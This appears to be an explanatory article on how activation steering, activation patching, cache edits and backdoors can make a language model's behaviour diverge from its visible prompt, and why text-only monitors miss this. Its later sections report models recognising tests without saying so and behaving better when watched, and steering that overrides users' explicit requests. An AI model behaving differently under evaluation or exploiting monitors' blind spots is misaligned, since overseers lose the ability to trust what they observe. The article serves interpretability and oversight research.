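# When a language model's internal activations override its prompt, and what this means for oversight

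## How a prompt becomes internal activations, and how the two can diverge

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes. On each run, the model converts the text it is given into more numbers, called activations, and uses them to predict the next word. The prompt therefore affects the next word only through the activations. People who use or supervise a model usually see only the text: the prompt, any reasoning the model writes out, its answer, and its calls to outside tools such as a search engine.

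The distinction between a prompt and the model's activations is usually harmless, because the activations follow from the text. It matters when somebody alters the activations during a run, or when training has tied a phrase to a response that no reader would guess. The model's behaviour can then follow an internal state that conflicts with the content or instructions in the visible text. This is an override, and an overseer who judges the model by its text may have no sign that it has happened.

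### From text to the next token

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool for showing newcomers the inside of a model, uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of". The model first splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The split varies by model, and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that it learned in training. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, each embedding has 3,584 numbers.

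The vector at each token position then passes through a stack of layers. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads it, computes something, and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

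leaving out a rescaling step. Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it arrives. Attn is attention, which moves information between positions, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a block that works on each position separately. Since layers only ever add, the final vector equals the embedding plus everything the layers contributed on the way. That is also why interference is easy. A vector that an outsider adds halfway up goes into the same sum, and the sum keeps no record of where its terms came from.

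The stream above the last token, "of", starts out as the embedding of a common preposition, and nobody could get Rome out of that. Attention brings in the Colosseum. At each position the layer computes three vectors from the stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current query with the key at every position so far, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, give the output at position $t$ as

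$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{tj} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})},$$

with $d_k$ the length of a key. The sums stop at $t$, so a position draws on itself and on earlier positions, never on later ones.

The model stores the keys and values it computes in a key-value cache, because later steps need them again and they do not change. One pass over the prompt fills the cache. After that, the model computes one new query, key and value per attention head for each new token and reads the earlier keys and values from memory. *ManifoldKV* (2026), a paper on compressing the cache, reports a size of 8.6 gigabytes for Llama-3.1-8B with 64,000 tokens of text, or roughly 130 kilobytes for a token that takes up a few bytes as text. The cache matters for oversight because its contents persist. *Global Importance Estimation for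 KV Cache Eviction* (2026) explains that a stored key and value may contribute to the attention output at every later step. A single alteration at one position can therefore keep affecting the model for the rest of a conversation.

After the top layer, the model compares the vector at the last position with a learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each comparison yields a score, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A decoder then picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to those probabilities. It adds the token to the text, and the process repeats.

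### Concepts as directions

Researchers can often find a concept such as "France" as a direction in these vectors, but seldom in any single number. Under what Barez and colleagues call the linear representation hypothesis, adding the direction to the activations shifts the model's behaviour towards the concept, and the activations' projection onto the direction measures roughly how strongly the concept is present. A common way to find the direction is to average the activations over prompts that have the concept and subtract the average over prompts that lack it.

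Two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Suppose the direction for France is $\phi = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1. The strength of France in an activation $h$ is then

$$\phi \cdot h = 0.6\,h_1 + 0.8\,h_2.$$

Suppose the Colosseum prompt produces $h = (2, -1.5)$. The strength of the France concept is then $1.2 - 1.2 = 0$, so the concept is absent. The activations $(2, 1)$ and $(-1, 3.25)$ both have strength 2 even though they differ in both coordinates, because the concept lies in the direction rather than in a single coordinate.

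Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, "Rome" with output vector $(1, -1)$ and "Paris" with output vector $(0.5, 1)$. A token's score is the dot product of its output vector and $h$. The table shows what happens when someone adds multiples of $\phi$ to the activation without changing the prompt.

| Activation | Strength of France | Score of "Rome" | Score of "Paris" | Probability of "Paris" |
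|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(2, -1.5)$, from the text | 0 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 0.02 |
| $(3.8, 0.9)$, after adding $3\phi$ | 3 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.48 |
| $(4.4, 1.7)$, after adding $4\phi$ | 4 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 0.77 |

The part of the activation at right angles to $\phi$ has length 2.5 in all three rows, so the change preserves anything else the model stored there. Real models, however, probably represent many more concepts than they have dimensions. If so, the directions cannot all be at right angles, and changing the activation along one affects others. Barez and colleagues also list concepts that do not fit the linear picture, and they warn that a direction that reliably changes a behaviour, such as refusing a request, may be only part of how the model represents that behaviour.

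### Two sources of override

In a run that nobody interferes with, the text and the weights fix the activations. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, write this for a given layer as

$$r_i = F(r_{<i}, s_i; \Theta),$$

where $r_i$ is the activation at position $i$, $r_{<i}$ stands for the activations at earlier positions, $s_i$ is the current token and $\Theta$ the weights. Apply the rule from the first token onward and the earlier activations drop out, because each of them came from text and weights too. The cache, for all its gigabytes, contains nothing that a person with the transcript and the weights could not compute again.

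Chatbots can give different answers to the same question, but *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) places the deliberate randomness in the decoder, after the model has computed its scores. Each token the decoder draws becomes part of the text, and that text determines the model's next scores, apart from small hardware differences. These arise because computers round as they add, and the order of addition varies between machines. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), outputs can therefore differ between types of graphics processor and between batch sizes (how many requests the machine handles together), even with identical weights and prompts and a decoder that always takes the most likely token. Anyone who recomputes activations to check them has to allow for these differences. They also need the full text, which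 often includes system instructions, retrieved documents and tool results that never appear in the chat window. An overseer who lacks these has an incomplete log, which is a different problem from activations diverging from the text and is easier to fix.

With that baseline, an override can come from an inserted state or from a text-computed one.

An inserted state arises when something other than the visible text and the weights changes the activations during a run. A person with access to the running model might add a steering vector, as in the table above, copy in activations recorded on another prompt (activation patching), or edit the cache. Running the same transcript through an untouched copy of the model does not reproduce the altered activations or the later ones computed from them. However, any words the model wrote because of the insertion remain in the transcript. If an insertion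 makes the model write "Paris", the model continues from that word even after the insertion has stopped.

A text-computed state is one that the model's weights produce from the text in the ordinary way, without anyone intervening in the run. A reader still cannot tell from the text what the state will do. The clearest case is a backdoor, a behaviour that training has tied to a particular trigger in the input. The trigger may be an innocent-looking phrase, which a reader can see without knowing what it does in this model. Comparing the state with one recomputed by an exact copy of the model does not help, because the copy reaches the same state from the same text.

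Insertion requires an attacker to have access to the machine while the model runs, whereas a backdoor requires access to the training data or the weights beforehand. Once the backdoor is in place, anyone who can type the trigger can use it.

### The conflict test

Researchers can test whether an internal state overrides the prompt by keeping the prompt fixed, changing the state, and seeing which of the two the model's behaviour follows. The test is more informative when the two conflict. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), an early work on steering, pairs the prompt "I hate you because" with a vector made by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". The vector pushes the model towards affection after a prompt that invites abuse, so the continuation has to go against one of them. The paper also pairs a neutral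 prompt, "I went up to my friend and said", with a vector for weddings. If the model then talks about weddings, the vector has some influence, but perhaps only enough to settle what the prompt left open.

When the two sources agree, it is even harder to tell from the output which one the model used. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, ask models what colour grass is after a prompt that makes a claim about it. If the claim is that grass is green, the answer "green" could come from the prompt or from what the model learned in training. The two can be told apart only when the prompt gives a different colour, such as purple. In this case the model computes both sources from text, but the same reasoning applies when one is inserted. It also applies to instructions. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) describes giving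 a model the same input twice, once with the usual instruction and once with a contrary one, because a correct answer under the usual instruction may just be habit. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023) uses a comparable design for inserted states, in which the examples in the prompt demonstrate one task while the experimenters insert the state belonging to another.

A changed answer can still mislead, because the edit may only have pushed the model towards a particular word. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) address this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* by editing an intermediate step. In a simplified arithmetic version, the model's written working shows 4, and the next instruction is to add 3. The experimenter leaves the written 4 in place but changes the internal state to the one for 6. An answer of 7 is consistent with the written 4, while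 9 is consistent with the edited state. The experimenter then keeps the edit and changes the instruction to "double it". If the model computes from the edited state, it now answers 12. If it answers 9 again, the edit had supplied the answer 9 rather than a 6 to compute with.

The test also needs controls. A random vector of the same length should not have the same effect, because that would mean any large disturbance could produce it. The behaviour should also match what the inserted state predicts, not just go wrong. Any claim that "the state overrides the prompt" must specify the strength of the intervention, since in the table above the text still has slightly more influence than the inserted state at $3\phi$ but less at $4\phi$. Even a successful intervention does not prove that the model relies on the same direction when left alone, as Shih, Winnicki and Cao emphasize.

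A backdoor calls for the reverse test, in which the experimenter leaves the trigger in the text and removes the internal state it produced. If the behaviour disappears, then the behaviour depended on that state.

### What text monitors read

A text monitor is a person or program that judges a model from its visible text alone. Monitors differ in how much of that text they receive. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) defines three monitors by their inputs, using $X$ for the prompt, $Z$ for the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts) and $O$ for the final answer or action. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) covers models that use tools and divides the text slightly differently.

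| Monitor | What it reads | What it does not read |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | $X$ | Anything the model writes |
| Prompt and answer | $X$ and $O$ | The chain of thought |
| Chain of thought (Anwar and colleagues) | $X$ and $Z$ | The answer or action |
| Actions only (Guan and colleagues) | Tool calls, tool responses, final answer | The chain of thought |
| All messages (Guan and colleagues) | The entire written record of the run | The activations |

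The word "internal" can be confusing here. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which introduces the work of Guan and colleagues, describes the chain of thought as a model's "internal reasoning". It is internal in the sense that users often don't see it. But for an overseer who can read it, it is text like any other, and the activations produce it just as they produce the answer.

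Access to the words is only half of what a monitor needs. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that writes everything relevant in French for a monitor that knows no French. Anwar and colleagues have a measure for this kind of failure, the information gap:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(O \mid X, Z)\,\|\,q(O \mid X, Z)\big)\big].$$

Here $\pi$ gives the probabilities of the model's possible outputs after a given prompt and reasoning, $q$ is the monitor's estimate of those probabilities, and KL is a standard measure of how far $q$ is from $\pi$. A backdoor fits this description well because the trigger is visible in $X$, yet $q$ is wrong about the output that follows. Anwar and colleagues point out that the gap falls to zero if the monitor predicts outputs with a copy of the model, since the copy responds to the text in the same way.

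Even a monitor that runs a perfect copy of the model on the same transcript can't account for a state inserted into the model's activations. The inserted state is in neither the text nor the weights, so the copy predicts what the model would have done without it. A monitor that also reads the answer or the actions can still flag a problem in them, without identifying the cause.

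## Adding a vector that works against the prompt

The simplest way to insert a state into a running model is to add a vector to its residual stream. This requires access to the activations and a set of example prompts, but no training. The model's behaviour then follows either the vector or the prompt, depending on the strength of each, and researchers have begun to measure this trade-off.

### Making and applying a steering vector

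Like the concept directions described earlier, a steering vector is usually the difference between two average activations. Both averages come from the same layer, over two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as harmful requests and harmless ones:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h_\ell(x).$$

Here $D^+$ and $D^-$ are the two sets, and $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, often at the last token of the prompt $x$. The subtraction cancels what the sets share, such as chat formatting, but keeps every difference between them, including unintended ones. If the harmful requests are also longer, part of the vector will represent length.

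To steer the model, a researcher adds a multiple of $v$ to the activation at token position $t$:

$$\tilde h_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t} + \alpha v.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the vector's strength, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the activations away from the concept. Some researchers add the vector at every token position, and others add it only at the positions of tokens the model generates.

Researchers usually find the right layer to steer by trial. Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, steer at each layer, count how often the output shows the target behaviour, and use the best layer in the real test. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found that steering typically worked in only one or a few layers and had no clear effect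 in the others.

How well a vector works also depends on which activations it is built from. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) compared sources on three models, with targets that included mentioning a given object, adopting a style and refusing. They counted a success only if the output showed the target and was still readable. At their best layer and strength, vectors built only from answers that display the behaviour, averaged over all their tokens, succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 48% for vectors built from the last token of a prompt that asks for the behaviour but contains no answer. Ye and colleagues conclude that the useful signal lies more in states where the model is about to produce the behaviour than in states that follow it.

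A vector can only be applied so strongly before the model's answers stop making sense. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) made vectors for 50 behaviours, from personality traits to punctuation habits, and applied them to Llama 3.1 8B at strengths from 1 to 20. Another model scored the outputs. As the strength increased, the target behaviour peaked at low to moderate values and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Across all trials, the steered answers averaged 44 out of 100 for relevance to the question. When Bas and Novak asked for the behaviour in the prompt instead, the averages were 79 and 82 for the two models they prompted. A model steered too hard stops following its prompt, but because it also stops making sense, this counts as damage rather than an override.

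The strengths in different papers are not comparable, because the vectors and the activations they are added to differ in length. A strength of 2 may change one model's output only slightly but ruin another's.

### Weighing a vector against examples in the prompt

Bigelow and colleagues put prompts and vectors on a common scale. They treat a model as if it held a belief about which of two concepts applies: a target persona $c$, such as a narcissist, or its complement $c'$, meaning any behaviour that does not fit the persona. Given a prompt $x$, Bayes' rule in logarithmic form says

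$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}.$$

The left side is the log-odds of the persona, which is zero when the two concepts are equally likely and positive when the persona is more likely. The first term on the right is the prior, the log-odds before the prompt supplies any evidence. Bigelow and colleagues write it as a constant, $b$. For a persona that safety training has suppressed, $b$ is well below zero.

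The last term is the evidence in the prompt. Suppose the prompt contains $N$ questions, each with the answer the persona would give. Earlier experiments had found diminishing returns from adding examples, so Bigelow and colleagues multiply $N$ by a discount of $N^{-\alpha}$, which makes the evidence $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$, where $\gamma$ is a constant. The exponent $\alpha$ describes how fast examples lose their value and is unrelated to the steering strength, which they call $m$.

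The effect of steering follows from the linear representation hypothesis. Suppose the log-odds of the persona depend on the activation $h$ through its dot product with a direction $d$, plus a constant. Adding $m$ copies of $d$ changes the dot product to

$$d \cdot (h + m d) = d \cdot h + m\lVert d\rVert^2.$$

The log-odds therefore rise by a fixed amount for each unit of $m$, whatever the prompt says. Since a real steering vector only approximates $d$, Bigelow and colleagues estimate that amount, $a$, from the model's behaviour. The whole formula is then

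$$L = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}, \qquad p(\text{persona's answer}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}.$$

On this account a vector changes the prior and examples add evidence, and the two simply sum. The persona becomes more likely than not when $L$ passes zero. Setting $L = 0$ and solving for $N$ gives the number of examples needed:

$$N^* = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

This holds as long as $am + b$ is negative. Once it is positive, the vector makes the persona more likely than not, even with no examples.

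The table gives the probability of the persona's answer for the illustrative values $a = 2$, $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. With this $\alpha$, four times as many examples supply twice the evidence.

| Examples in the prompt | Steered away ($m = -1$) | Unsteered ($m = 0$) | Steered towards ($m = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 98.2% | 99.8% | 99.97% |
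| Crossover $N^*$ | about 28 | 16 | about 7 |

Going from $m=-1$ to $m=1$ raises the log-odds by 4 in every row. With 16 examples, that turns an unlikely answer into a likely one. With no examples or with 64, the output hardly changes, so an observer might conclude that the vector does nothing. Adding examples also has diminishing returns, so it takes about 12 more to offset the first unit of negative steering, another 16 for the second and another 20 for the third.

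To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues used five sets of 1,000 questions, each built around a persona that the model would normally reject. The personas represented psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say a given statement. The persona's answer was "yes" to half the questions and "no" to the rest, so a general bias towards "yes" could not be mistaken for adopting the persona. The prompts held up to 128 examples answered as the persona would, so a negative vector in this experiment directly opposes the prompt. A many-shot jailbreak works the same way, with an attacker filling a long prompt with examples of the behaviour that training was meant to prevent.

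They fitted the four constants on some steering strengths and predicted the average behaviour at others. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98, averaged over the five personas, and the correlation between predicted and actual crossover points was 0.97. As the formula implies, behaviour changed slowly at first, then abruptly around the crossover, and then levelled off. A few more examples or a slightly stronger vector could switch the model from one persona to the other. With long prompts, however, the examples outweighed the vector at every strength tested, and the model gave the persona's answer almost every time.

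These correlations are less impressive than they sound, because the formula is an ordinary logistic regression on steering strength and a power of the number of examples, with four adjustable constants to fit a smooth surface of averages. The good fit supports the claim that vectors and examples add up on the log-odds scale, at least for moderate strengths, but it does not show that the model carries out Bayesian inference. The pattern broke down beyond a certain range of strengths, which differed between personas. Bigelow and colleagues also report models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, in which steering had no clear effect. The trade-off between vectors and examples concerns only the model's answers. A vector may have the same effect on the output as ten extra examples while producing activations that no prompt would.

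### Prompts on which steering fails or reverses

If the formula held for individual prompts, a vector would shift the log-odds by the same amount on each one. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured that shift for individual questions. They steered Llama-2-7B towards 36 behaviours and compared the log-odds of the desired answer over the other answer with and without the vector. On average the vectors worked, but on about a third of the questions they made the desired answer less likely. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

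Averaging can hide this kind of disagreement. If the activations in three pairs of prompts differ by $(3, 1)$, $(3, -1)$ and $(-2, 0)$, the steering vector is the mean of those differences, about $(1.3, 0)$. It points in roughly the same direction as the first two differences but directly opposite to the third. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better, and had the opposite effect less often, when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. It also worked better when the two sets of activations overlapped less along the steering direction.

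Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor compares the squared length of the vector with the scatter of the activations around each mean:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)},$$

where each trace adds up the variances of one set over all dimensions. Its correlation with how well steering worked was between 0.69 and 0.82, depending on the model. Bas and Novak, on the other hand, found no relationship between separation and success over their 50 behaviours ($r = -0.045$). The two results may not conflict, because Bas and Novak looked at the size of the gap between positive and negative examples without dividing by the scatter. A wide gap between two diffuse clouds says little about any single prompt. They also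 scored freely written answers, while Bhattarai and Alhanai measured shifts between fixed options.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) groups the prompts on which steering fails into clusters. In the most common cluster, which accounts for 30% to 90% of failures depending on the family of concepts, the prompt's activation has a negative projection on the steering direction even before steering. The paper attributes this to the model not representing the concept for that prompt. In another 10% to 27% of failures, the activation is in a region where small disturbances have large and erratic effects. A prompt that asks for the opposite of the target may well start with a negative projection too, which would make an override less likely to work.

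The effectiveness of steering also depends on the type of behaviour. Bas and Novak found that steering matched or slightly exceeded prompting for personality traits (steering scored 91 out of 100 and prompting 88 with the same model) and for misaligned behaviours such as deception and sycophancy (71 against 69). It did far worse at making the model write as a public figure (51 against 89). Imitating Marie Curie requires facts about her, and a single direction seems better at amplifying a tendency the model already has than at supplying knowledge. This is a safety concern because hallucination and power-seeking were among the traits that vectors amplified most.

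### Code in a library the user did not ask for

Rahman and colleagues tested vectors against explicit instructions. They used five pairs of programming alternatives, one of languages (Python and C++) and four of libraries. PyTorch and TensorFlow are used for machine learning, Matplotlib and Seaborn draw charts, NumPy and CuPy do numerical work, and STL and Boost are collections of C++ code. For each pair of libraries, they had ChatGPT write 100 prompts that asked for one library, 100 that asked for the other and 100 that named neither. For Python and C++, they adapted 162 existing programming problems. They used half of the prompts to choose the layer and the other half for the test. They tested CodeGemma-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and a larger model judged which language or library each answer used.

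With neutral prompts and no steering, the three models defaulted to popular choices such as Python and NumPy and rarely produced C++, Boost or CuPy. Adding the vectors changed this substantially. In CodeGemma they often determined the library almost completely, while in Llama the effect was weaker and less consistent.

Rahman and colleagues then steered the model towards one option in a pair while the prompt explicitly asked for the other. The vectors still changed the output, and in many cases the model wrote code for the library the vector favoured instead of the one the user had named. The vectors worked best towards PyTorch, TensorFlow, Python, STL and NumPy, and less reliably towards Boost, Seaborn and CuPy. Qwen2.5-Coder showed the strongest overrides and also the most lopsided, with a large effect towards one option in a pair and a small effect towards the other.

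Bigelow and colleagues' formula would predict this lopsidedness. A popular library starts with better prior odds, so the same amount of steering takes it further past the crossover. Part of the lopsidedness may instead come from how the programs were classified, since code that uses Seaborn or Boost usually also uses Matplotlib or the standard library, and the judge had to put it on one side or the other. The judge also did not check whether the code worked. Rahman and colleagues varied the steering strength for only one pair, Matplotlib and Seaborn in CodeGemma. Stronger vectors produced more of the target library but eventually led to repetitive or unfinished programs.

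Even so, this is good evidence for override. Each vector moved the code towards a specific alternative, which a large random disturbance would be unlikely to do, and the prompt explicitly named the opposite choice. It doesn't show how often override happens in general, because the result varied with the model and the target, the prompts were mostly synthetic, and the models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

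A company that runs a model can do the same to its customers' requests. In June 2026 Anthropic planned to do this with its model Claude Fable 5. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card (the report a developer publishes on a model's tests and safeguards), Anthropic announced that in a narrow set of cases it would modify queries and apply steering without telling the user, to avoid helping others develop frontier models. After heavy criticism, Anthropic changed the plan within 48 hours, and requests that trigger the safeguard now go visibly to an older model, Opus 4.8. Under the original plan, neither the prompt the user typed nor the answer they received would have shown any sign of steering.

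### Steering a model that recognises a test

Developers have a more benign reason to steer a model against its prompt, which is to make safety tests more informative. A test loses much of its value if the model recognises it and behaves better than it otherwise would, and the model's written reasoning does not reliably show whether this has happened. The UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models afterwards whether an interaction had been a test. Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it mentioned being tested without being asked in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures to show that a model that mentions tests less often need not be recognising them less often. One response is to leave the test unchanged and steer the model's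 activations towards their state in ordinary use.

Hua, Qin, Marks and Nanda tried this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2026), as Donnelly and colleagues describe. They trained a model to write type hints, optional labels in Python code, during evaluations but not in deployment. They also trained it to treat any contact with a fictional evaluation company as an evaluation. When they steered the model towards deployment, it wrote type hints less often. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues point out in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) that this worked even while the prompt still contained the evaluation cue. The conflict is clear because the prompt signals an evaluation, the vector signals deployment, and the model was trained to behave differently in each.

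Donnelly and colleagues then built their own test model, in which prompts had more influence than vectors in most comparisons. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. In some tests, they added a sentence to the system prompt that called the interaction an evaluation, a deployment, or not an evaluation. In others, they left out the sentence and steered with a vector from Hua and colleagues, applied at six layers. At each layer, the addition was 10% or 12% of the length of the residual stream, the most effective setting they found that did not harm performance. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the sign.

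| Test set | No change | Prompt: "evaluation" | Vector towards evaluation | Prompt: "not an evaluation" | Prompt: "deployment" | Vector towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 98.3 | 90.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 0.5 | 97.9 | 79.1 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 63.2 | 83.3 | 62.6 | 0.9 | 61.0 | 37.9 |
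| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 40.8 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 37.5 | 0.2 | 7.6 | 0.9 |

The vector and the prompt conflict most clearly on MMLU, whose multiple-choice format marks it as a test. The vector towards deployment lowered the rate by only 9 percentage points, while one sentence saying that this was not an evaluation lowered it almost to zero. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that vectors perform worse than prompts.

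Donnelly and colleagues' own figures suggest a narrower conclusion, that how a vector compares with a prompt depends at least as much on the prompt's wording as on the vector. The sentence about deployment had less effect than the vector on all 14 test sets they compared, including the five above. They suggest, sensibly, that this is because a model in deployment can still be under evaluation, so the sentence does not really contradict the exam format. A stronger vector might also have had a larger effect, but made the answers somewhat worse.

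Anthropic has used this kind of steering on its own models before release. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes its 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers made some vectors from contrasting statements, such as that a scenario was real or that it was fiction, and took others from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into components that people can often interpret. Steering with these vectors reduced how often the model remarked that it was being tested. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on the forum LessWrong, reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to 8% after the researchers subtracted the evaluation-awareness vector.

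Later results are more mixed. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour. The model cooperated more with harmful system prompts and misuse, but results on other evaluations changed little. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, reports a similar pattern for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from April 2026. Steering made it more cooperative with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even when steered, it misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without steering.

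Anthropic gives two readings of the Opus 4.6 result, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them. The model may be more likely to assist with misuse in real use than the tests suggest. Alternatively, checking for signs of a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users, and steering disabled a useful check.

A third possibility is that the vector acts on refusal directly. Refusal also corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in the activations. If the evaluation vector overlaps with that direction, subtracting the vector will make the model refuse less, whether or not it believes it is being tested. Such an overlap would roughly account for more cooperation with misuse and little change in deception.

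Feng and colleagues looked for this overlap in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. They worked with neurons, the individual units inside the MLP blocks, instead of adding a vector. They found the neurons whose activity changed most when the model remarked on being tested and fixed each at its average value for other text. Each neuron adds a set vector to the residual stream, and many of these vectors had a component along the refusal direction. Fixing the neurons made the model remark on tests less and refuse less.

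It refused less even on questions where it had never mentioned a test. On those, refusals fell from 56.5% to 46.4% when they fixed 30,000 neurons, and only to 54.5% when they fixed the same number of random ones. The missing remarks cannot explain that drop. To separate the remaining causes, Feng and colleagues repeated the intervention but left the model's refusal signal intact. If $\Delta$ is the change that the intervention makes to a layer's output and $\hat r$ is the refusal direction with length 1, they applied

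$$\Delta' = \Delta - (\hat r \cdot \Delta)\,\hat r,$$

which removes the part of the change that lies along $\hat r$. The model still rarely remarked on being tested, but about half of the lost refusals came back. By their estimate, 48% to 57% of the drop in refusal came from the direct effect on the refusal direction. The missing remarks about tests explained 4% to 10%, and these estimates were compatible with zero. The remaining 39% to 47% is an upper limit on the effect of unspoken awareness, because it also includes any other internal changes.

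For comparison, Feng and colleagues steered the same model with a vector built using Hua and colleagues' method. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents, the vector reduced refusals but only weakly reduced the model's remarks about testing. This fits the suspicion that steering against evaluation awareness can affect refusal directly, without first reducing that awareness.

A rise in harmful cooperation after steering is weak evidence about what a model would do if it believed it was in real use, unless the experimenters also steer with the refusal component removed. Anthropic's results may still be right, because Feng and colleagues measured the shares in one model and for neurons, and the overlap may be smaller in Claude.

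This uncertainty matters in practice because models are recognizing tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, internal readings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. According to cheema, the card gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

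## Replacing the internal state that the text produced

Steering keeps the activations that the text produced and adds a vector to them. Activation patching replaces some of them with activations from another run, in which the model read a different prompt. The prompt then describes one situation while some of the activations correspond to another, so patching suits the conflict test well. Patching experiments include some of the clearest cases of override. They also show that an edit can change a model's answer without changing the information the model computes from.

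### How activation patching works

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure for a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

1. Run the model on a source prompt, "The Louvre is in", and save its activations.
2. Choose a target prompt that differs in one respect, here "The Colosseum is in".
3. Choose a site, such as the residual stream at one layer and token position, or the output of a single attention head.
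4. Run the model on the target prompt and overwrite the activation at the site with the saved one. The later layers carry on from the new value.
5. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".

One way to measure the movement is the margin between the two answers,

$$M = \log p(\text{Paris}) - \log p(\text{Rome}),$$

which is negative in an ordinary run on the Colosseum prompt and positive in one on the Louvre prompt. A patched run usually lands somewhere between the two.

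The informative sites for a swap are between the first and last layers. Both prompts end in "in", so swapping the vector at that word before the first layer changes nothing. Swapping it after the last layer always produces "Paris", because the model computes its prediction directly from that vector.

The source prompt determines what the patch tests. A patch from "The Louvre is in" finds the activations that carry the landmark, while one from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds those that carry the language. A patch can't detect activations that are the same for the source and original prompts, such as any that mark the sentence as a statement about a location, because swapping them has no effect.

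### What a successful patch shows

If the patch produces "Paris", the new activation was sufficient to change the answer while the rest of the run still came from the Colosseum prompt. To test whether the model also needs that activation, the experimenter corrupts it in a run that would otherwise give the right answer and checks whether the answer becomes wrong.

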